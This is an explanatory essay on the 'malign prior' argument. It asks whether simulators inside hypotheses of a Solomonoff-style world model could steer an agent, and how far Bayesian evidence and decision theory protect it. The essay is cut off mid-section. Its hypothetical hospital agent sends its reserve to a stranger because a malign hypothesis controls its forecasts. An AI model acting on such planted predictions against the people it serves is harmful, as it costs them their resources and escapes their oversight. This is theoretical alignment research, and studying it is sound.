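# Whether an agent can avoid being influenced by malign hypotheses in its own world model

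## Agents, world models and malign hypotheses

Most formal theories of rational choice describe an agent that estimates the results of each available action and takes the one with the best expected result. The agent makes these estimates using a world model, which assigns probabilities to what will happen, including what would follow from each action. In these theories, the world model is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, each of which is a complete way of predicting the agent's observations. A problem arises if the mixture includes a malign hypothesis, which is one whose predictions somebody chose in order to steer the agent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that an otherwise ideal reasoner might give such hypotheses a good deal of weight. Agent theorists have disagreed ever since about how far an agent could protect itself.

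In a hypothetical case, an agent manages a hospital's money and has made good forecasts for years. One day its world model predicts that almost anything the agent could do will ruin the hospital, including paying wages, delaying them, calling in the auditors and doing nothing. The only exception is sending the hospital's reserve to a stranger's account. A simpler version of this case comes up in the discussion under Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), where a "black box" world model suddenly assigns a utility of minus ten billion to most available actions.

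The agent could make the transfer, or it could refuse despite its own forecast that refusing leads to ruin. It could call in the auditors to find out where the forecast came from, but the world model also predicts the outcome of that action. A human onlooker would probably urge the agent to conclude that its world model is faulty, but that conclusion is another belief about the world, which the agent would have to get from somewhere.

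### The standard agent

The usual construction combines a prior that gives each hypothesis a starting weight, a rule for changing the weights as observations come in, and a rule for choosing actions. The best-known example is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes how AIXI works. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from the environment. It picks actions that lead to high expected reward across all the computable environments it might be in. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this mixture of environments a "world model".

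Write H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on for the hypotheses, and w₁, w₂, w₃ for their weights, which are positive and add up to no more than 1. If Hᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to a run of observations x, then the agent's own probability for x is the weighted sum:

P(x) = w₁H₁(x) + w₂H₂(x) + w₃H₃(x) + …

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* calls this sum a Bayes mixture. When a new observation o arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to o, and divides by the probability that the whole mixture gave to it:

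new wᵢ = old wᵢ × Hᵢ(o) / P(o)

Both probabilities here take the earlier observations into account. The weights before any observation are the prior, and the weights afterwards are the posterior. As *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* points out, the division only keeps the weights adding up to 1, while the multiplication shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave the observation a higher probability. Suppose H₁ starts at 0.9 and H₂ at 0.1, and the agent observes an event to which H₁ gave a probability of 0.5 and H₂ gave 0.1. The products are 0.45 and 0.01, so the posterior weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. If both hypotheses had given the event the same probability, their weights would not have changed, so observations can separate two hypotheses only where the hypotheses disagree about what the agent will observe.

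An agent may therefore never settle on the true hypothesis. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) notes that the posterior may fail to concentrate on the truth if a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions in the long run. The agent's predictions, and the decisions based on them, can still be good in that case. But they may not be if the rival agrees with the truth for years and then departs from it at one important decision.

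Last comes the choice rule. If Uᵢ(a) is the utility that hypothesis i leads the agent to expect from action a, then the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + w₃U₃(a) + …

with posterior weights, and the agent takes the action for which the sum is highest. AIXI in its original form adds up rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the construction to a general class of utility functions, so the puzzle does not hang on the agent having a reward signal.

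The hospital agent can now do its calculation using two hypotheses. Under the ordinary one, paying the wages is mildly good and giving away the reserve is bad. The other is the hypothesis that produced the strange forecast.

| | Weight | Pay the wages | Send the reserve away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hypothesis | 0.999999 | 10 | −100 |
| Strange hypothesis | 0.000001 | −10,000,000,000 | 0 |

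Paying the wages has an expected utility of about 10 − 10,000, or −9,990, while sending the reserve away has one of about −100. So the agent sends the money, even though doing so is almost certainly a mistake. With these stakes, the strange hypothesis determines the choice once its weight exceeds roughly one in 91 million. If it predicted a loss of only 1,000 from paying the wages, it would need a weight of about 10 percent. A hypothesis can therefore control a choice if either its weight or its stakes are large enough, and the calculation doesn't include where the hypothesis came from or whom its predictions serve.

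### The Solomonoff prior

The weights in the table are invented. A theory of rational belief ought to supply them, and the most general proposal is the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It applies to any observations that one can write as a string of bits. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The prior probability of the string x is then

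M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that makes U print a string beginning with x

with the length of p in bits. (Strictly, the sum counts only minimal programs, so that a program and its own idle extensions do not count twice.) One way to read the formula is to imagine feeding U a stream of coin tosses: a particular program of 20 bits turns up with a probability of one in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Short programs dominate, and a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight. To predict, the agent compares continuations. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of someone who has seen 0101 and wants the next bit; the answer comes from comparing M(01010) with M(01011).

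*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a closely related definition that fits the three-part agent more directly. It lists the hypotheses in a fixed order and gives the i-th hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of i, is the length of the shortest program that prints i. Under either definition, each computable hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the length of its shortest program.

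No machine can calculate these numbers, because evaluating the sum requires knowing which programs will ever print x. A program that has run for a million years without printing anything may still print x, and no general procedure can determine in advance whether it will. It may therefore seem odd to base a concern about agents on a prior that no agent could compute.

The Solomonoff prior is a useful test case because it includes every computable hypothesis, so a bad decision cannot be blamed on a missing one. According to *Universal Learning Theory*, it is also guaranteed to predict excellently as long as the observations come from some computable probability distribution. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* defends AIXI, which relies on this prior, as a yardstick for practical systems even though AIXI is infeasible. If malign hypotheses can influence even a reasoner this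 good, better learning from data is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

The ideal case supports only limited conclusions. The prior depends on the choice of U. The standard defence is that priors built on different computers converge as data accumulate, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this defence is weaker than it looks, since computable approximations to those priors need not converge. A result about the uncomputable ideal may therefore not apply to any predictor that someone could run. The guarantee also assumes a computable world, and a world that contains the uncomputable predictor or reacts to its output is not computable.

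Other writers think the uncomputability matters little. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay prefers to reason about a finite version, which gives equal weight to all programs up to some length and limits their running time, and notes that it keeps an analogue of the main error bound. Vanessa Kosoy goes further in a review of Xu's essay, arguing that framing the problem in terms of Solomonoff induction makes it wrongly seem to be caused by Solomonoff induction. Kosoy thinks the problem needs only a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own actions and observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what other civilisations might want. Kosoy supports this with an informal argument and leaves the formal analysis for later, so it remains a conjecture. It does explain why the Solomonoff prior works better as a test case, where one can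 state the premises exactly, than as a description of any particular agent.

### What makes a hypothesis malign

A hypothesis is malign if it describes or contains an agent that chooses the hypothesis's predictions in order to steer the decisions of whoever relies on them.

A hypothesis can contain agents. Xu's essay illustrates this with the task of predicting what a certain person will type next. One program for this task simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning, with instructions for finding the right keyboard. A further program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and reads its answer off their simulation. That last program is a hypothesis with agents in it, and the agents can alter what it predicts. Here, "simulators" means inhabitants who reproduce the deciding agent's observations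 in order to influence it. The program may consist of some simple physical laws and a place to read the output, with the plan to manipulate arising among the creatures that evolve there, so nobody needs to have written hostile instructions into it.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* illustrates the steering with an example. People want to know what a colleague would conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so they ask a predictor for the colleague's report in advance. Somewhere else, aliens guess which data the predictor has received. They build their own predictors, feed them the same data, and follow it with a message that would let the aliens take over if the people read it as the colleague's report. The hypothesis that the next bits will come from the aliens fits all the data the people's predictor has seen.

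Some writers include the weight of the hypothesis in the definition of "malign". A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay counts a simulating agent as malign towards another agent if, given the observations, the world in which the simulation happens is more probable than the real one. This definition covers the most alarming case, but it would leave out the hypothesis in the hospital table, which still has its intended effect despite a weight of one in a million. So it is better to use "malign" to describe the origin and purpose of the predictions and to treat weight, the subject of Christiano's argument, separately.

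Malign hypotheses are easy to confuse with ordinary false ones, which make up most of any rich mixture. An ordinary false hypothesis might underestimate winter admissions and lose the hospital money, but nobody chose its errors to affect important decisions, and observations tend to reduce its weight. A malign hypothesis may predict perfectly until the decision its simulators care about.

A pessimistic hypothesis differs from a malign one in that nobody chose its predictions to steer the agent toward an action that benefits them. If it predicts bankruptcy whatever the agent does, it lowers the expected utility of every action by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If it is pessimistic about particular actions, it can change the agent's choice, as when it predicts that delaying wages will cause a strike.

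Suppose instead that a swindler writes to the agent, saying that the hospital will burn unless the agent sends the reserve. The writer is honest under some of the agent's hypotheses and a fraud under others. The agent treats the letter as an observation and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight between these hypotheses according to how well each accounts for it. An agent with sensible hypotheses about swindlers can handle this. But the agent uses the malign hypothesis itself to interpret letters, so it never receives that hypothesis as a message it could doubt.

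A malign hypothesis is hardest to distinguish from a true belief that one is being manipulated. If an extortionist really has planted a bomb in the hospital, a hypothesis that predicts an explosion unless the hospital pays is accurate and useful, because the extortionist has changed the agent's world. In the malign case, the stranger has power only over a hypothesis about the hospital, not over the hospital itself. The two cases are harder to separate when simulations are involved. In the discussion under a 2016 article on the wiki Arbital, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, one participant imagines a distant superintelligence that actually runs millions of copies of an agent. If the agent concludes that it is probably one of the copies, it is unclear whether it has made an error. Another participant replies that calling such a belief true or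 false already assumes too much philosophy.

Wyeth long agreed with the agent's conclusion, arguing that if the universal prior is sound reasoning and gives simulators serious weight, we should too, and "it's not really an attack at all". Wyeth partly changed position after noticing that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Simulators might exploit this mistake about its own situation, though Wyeth still doubts that the attack works in practice. The definition of a malign hypothesis should not require the hypothesis to be false, because the same hypothesis, with the same simulators and the same purpose, would be true for a copy of the agent inside the simulation and false for the original outside it, and neither can tell from its observations which one it is.

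"Malign" is therefore a description applied from outside the agent, by someone who knows who chose the predictions. Within the agent there is only a prediction and a weight. As one commenter on Wyeth's essay puts it, "They're just beliefs about the way the world is." Kosoy's review includes a story that shows how such a belief might come about. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world, and it wants to help whoever summoned it. It solves their problem easily but still wonders why it sees the world through its own eyes rather than a milkmaid's. Simulators would be an excellent explanation, since they would have reason to concentrate on the point of view of someone so powerful. The being decides that the simulators are its true summoners and starts serving them. It regards this conclusion as the answer to its puzzle and never notices an intrusion.

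### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Expected utility theory does not specify how to work out what would follow from an action. The choice of method matters most visibly in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

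An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action would cause. Whether or not the money is in the closed box, taking the clear box as well adds $1,000, so the agent takes both.

Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about everything correlated with it. If an evidential agent takes one box, that box is 99 percent likely to be full, so the agent takes one box for an expected $990,000 rather than both for an expected $11,000.

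An agent using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, chooses a whole policy from its prior, before conditioning on its observations. Like an evidential agent, it takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem, because that policy leads the predictor to fill the box. The two agents differ if the second box is also clear and they can see the million inside. Evidential and causal agents then take both boxes, but the updateless agent still takes only the second, because the predictor would have left it empty if it had foreseen any other policy.

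Updateless reasoning relies on logical counterfactuals, suppositions about what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave an output other than its actual one. Researchers have not agreed on a formal account of them. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten. If the agent knows itself well enough to be sure it will take the five, it assigns probability zero to taking the ten, and the usual formula for the expected utility of taking the ten divides by zero.

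Some people hope that the right decision theory will solve the problem of malign hypotheses. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one participant suspects that the problem is more about decision theory than epistemology, because an agent that would never do what simulators want gives them no reason to simulate it. Another replies that an agent needs a model of its situation to reason this way, and that this model comes from the same prior. Newcomb's problem illustrates this reply. All three decision theories take the description of the boxes and the predictor as given, so if somebody had planted a false description, each theory's calculation would be correct but based on a false premise.

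### Acting against the model and finding out that one should

The reply in that discussion is that an agent cannot simply decide to act independently of its beliefs on the grounds that they are malign, and that deciding they are malign would require another belief. The first claim is about whether an agent can act against its world model, and the second is about whether it can find out that it should.

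An agent could have either ability without the other. The hospital agent in the table is already 99.9999 percent sure that the strange hypothesis is false, and it might even have worked out that the forecast serves the stranger. It still transfers the money, because its choice rule multiplies the small remaining probability by ten billion. If the same agent had a fixed rule against ever sending more than a tenth of the reserve to anyone, it would keep most of the money despite its world model's predictions, without having discovered anything about that model. The rule would also block a larger transfer when the hospital really was on fire and the stranger's account belonged to the fire brigade.

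## How a malign hypothesis gains and keeps weight

The hospital example assumes that the strange hypothesis has a weight of one in a million. Christiano argued in 2016 that a reasoner using the universal prior would give a malign hypothesis that much weight, and perhaps enough to dominate its predictions.

### Christiano's argument

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program takes to run. A program of a few lines therefore counts as simple even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe before printing anything. Some such programs describe whole worlds. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which sets out the argument in detail, gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the number of its live neighbours. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in 96, 39, 32 or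 even 6 bytes, depending on the language.

Some of these worlds contain agents. Xu expects evolution to occur in many worlds with simple laws. Agents with goals tend to gather resources and spread, so they control more of their world the longer the program runs. Xu guesses that a starting pattern of 8 by 8 cells would be enough to produce intelligent life in the Game of Life, and that the rule, the pattern and the instructions for reading out an answer would together take about 16 bytes. Xu's range for such worlds is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

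The inhabitants can affect what their program predicts, because the program has to turn events in their world into a string of bits. If it does this by reading one cell at regular intervals, for example, whoever controls that cell controls the prediction. Xu imagines a program that simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could change this program's output by moving iron to or from the Moon, and this would very slightly change the predictions of anyone who relies on the universal prior. That program is too elaborate to have much weight, but the inhabitants of a simple world could work out which read-out rules are shortest and concentrate on controlling the places those rules read.

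The simulators might do this to gain resources in other worlds. If a civilisation somewhere uses the universal prior to make an important decision, anyone who controls the prior's predictions can influence that decision. So the simulators look for important decision makers, reproduce their observations so far, and write those observations where the program will read them. The program then fits everything the decision maker has seen. When the decision comes, the simulators switch to writing whatever would sway it in their favour.

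Xu argues that deception adds nothing to a program's length, because the program contains only some laws, a starting pattern and a read-out rule, and the simulated world's inhabitants come up with the deception themselves. Xu is replying to the objection that a program that predicts correctly and then gives deceptive predictions should be longer than one that only predicts correctly, and so should get less weight.

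Xu uses an imaginary programming language to illustrate how the shortest way to predict one world could involve simulating another. In this language, programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to put ordinary code inside quotation marks and add a short command to run it. Any safety features of the imaginary language would then be useless, because nearly every short program would bypass them.

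Simulators can also improve their position by being selective. The universal prior depends on the choice of computer, so simulators can concentrate on reasoners whose version of the prior gives the simulators' world a short description. Xu puts the share of such reasoners at between one in a million and one in a billion, and supposes that one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. By ignoring everything else, simulators can give each case they care about between a billion and a trillion times as much weight as they could by spreading their efforts evenly, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

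All these figures are rough. One reviewer of Xu's essay complains that the argument doesn't estimate how many programs of a given length contain such civilisations, or how many reasoners those civilisations would have to divide their efforts among, although its strength depends on both numbers. The reviewer would like to see attempts at numerical estimates, or at least an account of what goes wrong in making them.

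### Comparing description lengths

A malign hypothesis has to compete with the ordinary one, in which the observations come from a real planet. Wei Dai compared the lengths of the two programs in a comment that Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. For simplicity, Wei Dai supposes that both worlds have the same laws of physics and differ only in how they began. The simulators have colonised their world and can run a trillion simulations at once. Each one is a physical reconstruction of the agent's planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. The programs then have these lengths:

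Real planet: K(laws) + K(start of the agent's world) + K(pointer to the planet)

One simulation: K(laws) + K(start of the simulators' world) + K(pointer to the simulation)

K is again the length of the shortest program that prints the item in brackets when given the items before it.

The laws take the same length to describe in both lines. The start describes how each world was arranged at the beginning, and the simulators' world doesn't need a longer description there than the agent's. The simulators, their computers and their nanobots add no length, because they develop as the program runs the laws forward. The pointer specifies where to read the observations, and Wei Dai assumes a simulation is about as easy to locate in its world as the planet is in its own. The two totals are therefore nearly equal, so each simulation has about the same weight as the real planet. Since there are a trillion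 simulations, Wei Dai concludes that together they far outweigh the real planet in the agent's predictions.

Wei Dai adds that this requires civilisations at the agent's stage of development to be fairly likely to run such simulations later. Some would choose not to or be unable to, but the others would each run enough simulations to more than make up for them.

A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so multiplying by the number of simulations gives an advantage of up to 40 bits. This step is the most open to doubt. If the program locates the observations by coordinates, every place in a world of a given size needs coordinates of about the same length, so a trillion suitable places have a trillion times the weight of one. But a program could instead describe the simulations as a group and then pick one out by number. Numbering a trillion items takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage. A participant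 in the discussion of Wyeth's essay denies that running a trillion simulations gives a civilisation a trillion times the weight it would get from one. Wei Dai's comparison doesn't settle which kind of pointer is shorter. Even without the extra factor, a simulated planet would start with roughly the same weight as the real one.

### Whether a correct belief can be an attack

If Wei Dai's accounting is right, it's not obvious that anyone has attacked the agent. Suppose a trillion simulated agents and one real agent all have the same observations. If each believes it is probably simulated, a trillion are right and one is wrong. It also makes sense for them to consider what the simulators want, because in almost every case the simulators control what happens next. On this view, the real agent is just unlucky. This was Wyeth's original objection to Christiano's argument.

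Wyeth's view changed in conversations at a conference on agent foundations, above all with Sam Eisenstat. The deciding point was that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs inside the world it predicts. A person wondering about the source of their observations already knows that those observations reach something that reasons, such as a brain or a computer. But the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction include programs that print readings from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so the ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits to single out a camera attached to a reasoning machine.

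A bridge rule is the set of instructions that connects a physical world to an agent's observations. Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* estimates that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. That would make the ordinary hypothesis rather long, even if the world is simple.

A malign hypothesis can avoid part of this penalty. Simulators want to influence decision makers and have no reason to reproduce the view from inside a star, so their program doesn't need to rule it out. The following invented figures show how this could matter.

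| Bits needed for | Ordinary hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' laws of physics | 0 | 40 |
| Reading an answer out of the simulators' world | 0 | 30 |
| The laws of the agent's world | 60 | 60 |
| Singling out decision makers from everything else | 90 | 0 |
| Which decision maker | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 280 |

The malign program is 20 bits shorter than the true one, so it starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. This lead arises because the ordinary hypothesis uses 90 bits to specify a fact that any reasoner inside the world could take for granted, not because of anything the agent has observed. Under a prior that assumed this fact, as priors designed for embedded agents are meant to, the ordinary hypothesis would need only 210 bits and would be far ahead. So the agent's belief that it is probably simulated would be a mistake that simulators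 could exploit.

Wyeth doubts that singling out decision makers could take many more bits than describing the simulators' physics. Intelligent life takes over the simulators' world, so a program could use that world to define intelligence and then search the agent's world for something similar. In the table, the 90 bits would become 40 plus the length of the search instructions, and that change might eliminate the lead.

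Wyeth compares the whole argument to an old one for the existence of God. Someone surprised to be a conscious being rather than a rock might infer that a conscious creator took a personal interest in them, and then try to do what the creator wants for fear of punishment. Wyeth at first thought this was just a bad argument that Solomonoff induction would reject because God is a complicated hypothesis. Wyeth now thinks it would carry more weight in Solomonoff induction than it does with people, because people don't find it surprising that whoever is asking the question can think.

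### What the simulators would need

Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but thinks that it demands a lot of the simulators and of the agent's world:

- The simulators' world must have a short description.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence directly, it would be simpler to use that description to locate the real agent.
- Life must probably evolve fairly quickly, since pointing to a very late time may take many bits.
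- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing worlds that they can't physically reach. Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have a lot of computing power.
- They may need to coordinate with simulators in other worlds, who could be hard for them to reason about.
- The agent's world must be computable and preferably simple, or they would have to run far more simulations to include it.
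- The agent must be able to reason about the simulators, which is presumably hard.

Some of these conditions may be easier to meet than others. Xu points out that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a program that starts reading at a late time need not be much longer. Coordination is harder because simulators in a hundred worlds might push the same decision in different directions, and their efforts may cancel out. Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of one in a hundred, which would give each a hundredth of the gains on average, but this depends on all of them keeping to the arrangement. A commenter on Wyeth's essay argues that an agent that learns it is in a simulation still learns nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth replies that their wishes would be predictable in principle if a single world dominated, and that different simulators might share enough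 values to push in the same direction.

The simulators would also have to guess which part of their world the program reads, because nothing they can observe depends on it. Xu expects them to write to many likely places at once. Christiano replies more broadly that the ordinary hypothesis has a similar problem, since one particular camera is a strange place for a program to read from, so only the difference between the two hypotheses' complexity penalties matters.

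Even if all the conditions hold, Wyeth doesn't expect the malign hypothesis to start far ahead of other hypotheses, and expects it to lose weight over time. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and is unsure whether the question is purely academic.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist developed the worry about computing power in August 2024, in one of the ten posts listed on the index page *Malign Prior Arguments*. The simulators live in a computable world, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. Although they can influence this ideal prior, they can't work out how to use that influence. At most they can simulate, and so understand, someone who uses a practical substitute. But a practical reasoner has limited time and would favour programs that give answers quickly. Running a whole world until its inhabitants start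 simulating other worlds would take an enormously long time, so the simulators can't influence such a reasoner.

Simulating such a reasoner is also circular. For the plan to work, the reasoner must be running the simulators' own program as one of its hypotheses. An exact simulation of the reasoner would therefore contain a slower copy of the simulators' world, which would contain an even slower copy, and so on. The simulators would see the reasoner read their message only long after they had to write it.

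The best reply is that simulators can predict a reasoner without running it. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post imagines being one of ten experts who advise a government. Each expert can guess which signals the government will trust and where the other experts are weak, without building a second government with copies of all ten experts. Chess programs face a similar regress, because a player has to think about an opponent who is thinking about the player, but they can still play well if they treat distant moves as random. The participant adds that one can restate the problem using a finite set of programs that always finish, some of which would still contain clever agents.

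In response, nostalgebraist argues that the errors in these shortcuts might not stay small. Each level of the regress depends on the one below, so small errors could change the whole result, just as the thin layer of slow air next to a wing strongly affects its flight. The shortcuts make the plan conceivable, but nobody in the discussion offers a mathematical model in which the simulators' message gets through, and one participant says repeatedly that such a model is needed. Xu thinks that penalising slow programs might reduce the weight of simulated civilisations, but that one with very fast inhabitants could still get the most weight.

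### Why evidence may come too late

A hypothesis that predicts badly loses weight under Bayes' rule, and a theorem limits the total error of Solomonoff induction. Each error is measured in bits. If the reasoner gave probability p to what happened, it loses −log₂ p bits. It loses 1 bit on an event it gave a probability of one half, and about 20 bits on an event it gave a probability of one in a million.

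Suppose that the true program is 300 bits long, as in the table. The mixture includes this program with a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰, and the other programs can only add to the total. So for any run of observations x,

P(x) ≥ 2⁻³⁰⁰ × H(x)

where H(x) is the probability that the true program gives to x. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss can exceed the true program's by at most 300 bits, however long the run is. This is a strong guarantee. Over a billion predictions, the reasoner loses at most 300 bits more than it would have lost if it had known the truth from the start, so nearly all of its predictions must be nearly as good as the true program's.

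But the theorem limits only the total loss, and the errors can come at any time. Suppose the malign program in the table has predicted everything correctly so far and still outweighs the true program by 2²⁰ to 1. At the important decision, it makes a confident false prediction. The mixture has given the actual outcome a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, so it loses about 20 bits, well within the bound of 300. Even if the mixture had already lost 280 bits while learning to predict as well as the malign program, the bound would still allow exactly 20 more. The same is true of any malign program shorter than the true one, because the difference in length determines both how many bits the mixture loses on the false prediction and how many the bound still allows.

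Bayes' rule then removes the malign hypothesis, but the hospital has already sent its reserve away. If the hypothesis had instead given the false outcome a probability of 99.9 percent and the true outcome 0.1 percent, its lead over a true program that was sure of the true outcome would fall from about a million to one to about a thousand to one, and it would still control the next prediction.

A malign hypothesis may never have to make a false prediction that the agent can check. Once the hospital agent has given the money away, it never finds out what paying the wages would have done. If the malign and ordinary hypotheses predict the same observations after the transfer, their relative weights stay the same. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* notes that threats may therefore stay credible longer than promises. An agent that obeys the simulators can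 see whether the promised reward arrives, but it would have to disobey to find out whether a threat was real.

Two participants in the same discussion disagree about whether error bounds rule out malign hypotheses. One defends the finite version of Solomonoff induction as a predictor that works well. The other asks how anyone could know that the programs it finds don't have goals of their own. The defender answers that the error bounds guarantee it, and adds that they limit the total error over all the data, not just the long-run average. The critic already knows this, and replies that a program with goals would also predict very well overall and could choose when to make its few false predictions.

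The arithmetic supports the critic. The defender is right that the errors must be few, but those few could include the ones that an agent making irreversible decisions needs to avoid. The defender also accepts that the bound wouldn't protect a real machine if the programs it runs could do more than print predictions, for example by interfering with the hardware.

An agent can rule out some malign hypotheses as time passes. Each malign hypothesis has to specify when the simulators will intervene, and if nothing happens at that moment, the agent's observations refute it. But Wei Dai notes that the simulators can then stop the simulation and start another from a record in which nobody has intervened, so there are always malign hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen.

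Wyeth answers that the moments with short descriptions gradually run out. There are only 2,047 descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, so they can pick out at most about 0.2 percent of the first million moments. An agent that lives through enough of these moments without interference should conclude that it isn't in that kind of simulation. But this could take a very long time, because the description length needed to number the moments grows slowly, from 20 bits for a million moments to 30 bits for a billion. Wyeth accepts that fear of the simulators could affect the agent for many years, especially around important decisions.

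John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic about evidence. In a review of Xu's essay, he argues that, given enough data, no computable method can predict better than Solomonoff induction in any computable world. Agents inside a hypothesis would then be unable to depart from the truth without losing their influence. People could therefore remove malign hypotheses by supplying enough data before asking for predictions, although nobody can calculate how much would be enough.

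Wentworth recognises that the guarantee fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its outputs, as AIXI's world does, and so thinks the problem lies in the predictor's situation and not in the prior alone. Wentworth expects that a good theory of how agents reason about worlds that contain them would eliminate the problem.

A reply to the review argues that malign behaviour requires only that the agent gets no feedback on some important decisions, and that some of its hypotheses contain agents who can recognise those decisions. Those agents can tell the truth about everything else, so other data won't expose them. Wentworth likes this framing and adds that, to expose them, the data would have to include every kind of decision they could recognise, with the right answers. The writer of the reply points out that people might not identify the dangerous cases in advance, and that the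 first such case could be a catastrophe.

The same writer doubts that the problem will matter much in realistic cases, because a reasoner whose hypotheses contain agents much cleverer than itself is making poor use of its computing power, and there are other reasons not to build one. This is a reason to expect well-designed reasoners to avoid the problem, but it doesn't help an agent that already has such a hypothesis.

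It is therefore unsettled whether the universal prior would give malign hypotheses much weight. They might also gain weight in some other way, and David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the case for them doesn't really depend on Solomonoff induction. The questions of whether an agent could act against such a hypothesis or recognise one are the same wherever the weight comes from. Suppose, then, that an agent's world model gives serious weight to a malign hypothesis and that the agent's observations have not removed that weight.

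## Why an agent cannot simply ignore its world model

The plainest argument that an agent can't disregard what the malign hypothesis predicts and carry on as before is that a better decision theory would still need a model of the agent's situation. A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* raised this objection.

### The argument

The participant makes the case over several short replies. It has four premises:

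1. A decision theory needs a model of the decision problem before it can choose an action.
2. The agent gets that model only from its prior and its observations.
3. Inside the agent, a malign hypothesis is an ordinary belief about the world.
4. No ranking of actions is independent of all beliefs.

If all four are true, replacing one decision theory with another doesn't remove the influence, because the new theory works from the same model.

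Textbook problems such as Newcomb's come with a true description, which makes the first two premises easy to overlook. In practice, an agent has to learn which problem it faces. If a malign hypothesis has enough weight, the agent's decision theory works from the description the simulators wanted it to have. The third premise means that nothing in this description looks suspect. The fourth is meant to rule out ignoring the whole description, because an agent can't compare the results of its actions without some view of what those results would be.

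In a separate exchange in the same discussion, one participant thinks that an agent using causal decision theory is fairly safe, because it makes no acausal trades, which are bargains between parties who can't communicate and rely on predicting each other. The other participant describes a causal agent that discovers a distant civilisation running trillions of simulated copies of it and rewarding the copies that obey. The agent works out that 99.9 percent of its copies are in these simulations. It therefore has a causal reason to obey, since obeying would very probably cause a reward.

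According to this participant, a causal agent assigns too much probability to being simulated, while an updateless agent places too much value on the simulators' offer. Both make their mistake because their prior gives too much weight to the simulators' world. The first participant doubts that the hypothesis would get that much weight or keep it, but this doesn't imply that a causal agent could ignore the hypothesis while it had that weight.

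### The black-box version

In the discussion's first version of the problem, an agent begins to think that a demon may be simulating it and will impose an enormous loss unless its next action is the one the demon wants. This version raises side questions, such as whether the demon exists, how the agent could know what the demon wants, and whether the demon would bother with an agent that never gives in.

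The participant who proposed the four premises then removes the demon. The agent is left with only a black-box world model that suddenly predicts −10¹⁰ for most available actions, and has no simulation to believe in. The participant says this is what it is like to be an agent with malign hypotheses in its world model.

The restatement shows that the argument depends little on Christiano's story about other universes. The agent would face the same choice if a programming error or a corrupted file had produced the prediction. But the reply from logical counterfactuals is that simulators have no reason to simulate an agent that would never obey them. This reply requires simulators whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and the black box version leaves them out. A supporter of the reply could fairly object that the restatement removes what would have protected the agent.

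A theorem about AIXI formalizes the black-box case. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior". They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and any universal mixture of environments. They then add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The added environment has a prior weight of ½, and the original mixture has a weight of ε/2 for a small ε.

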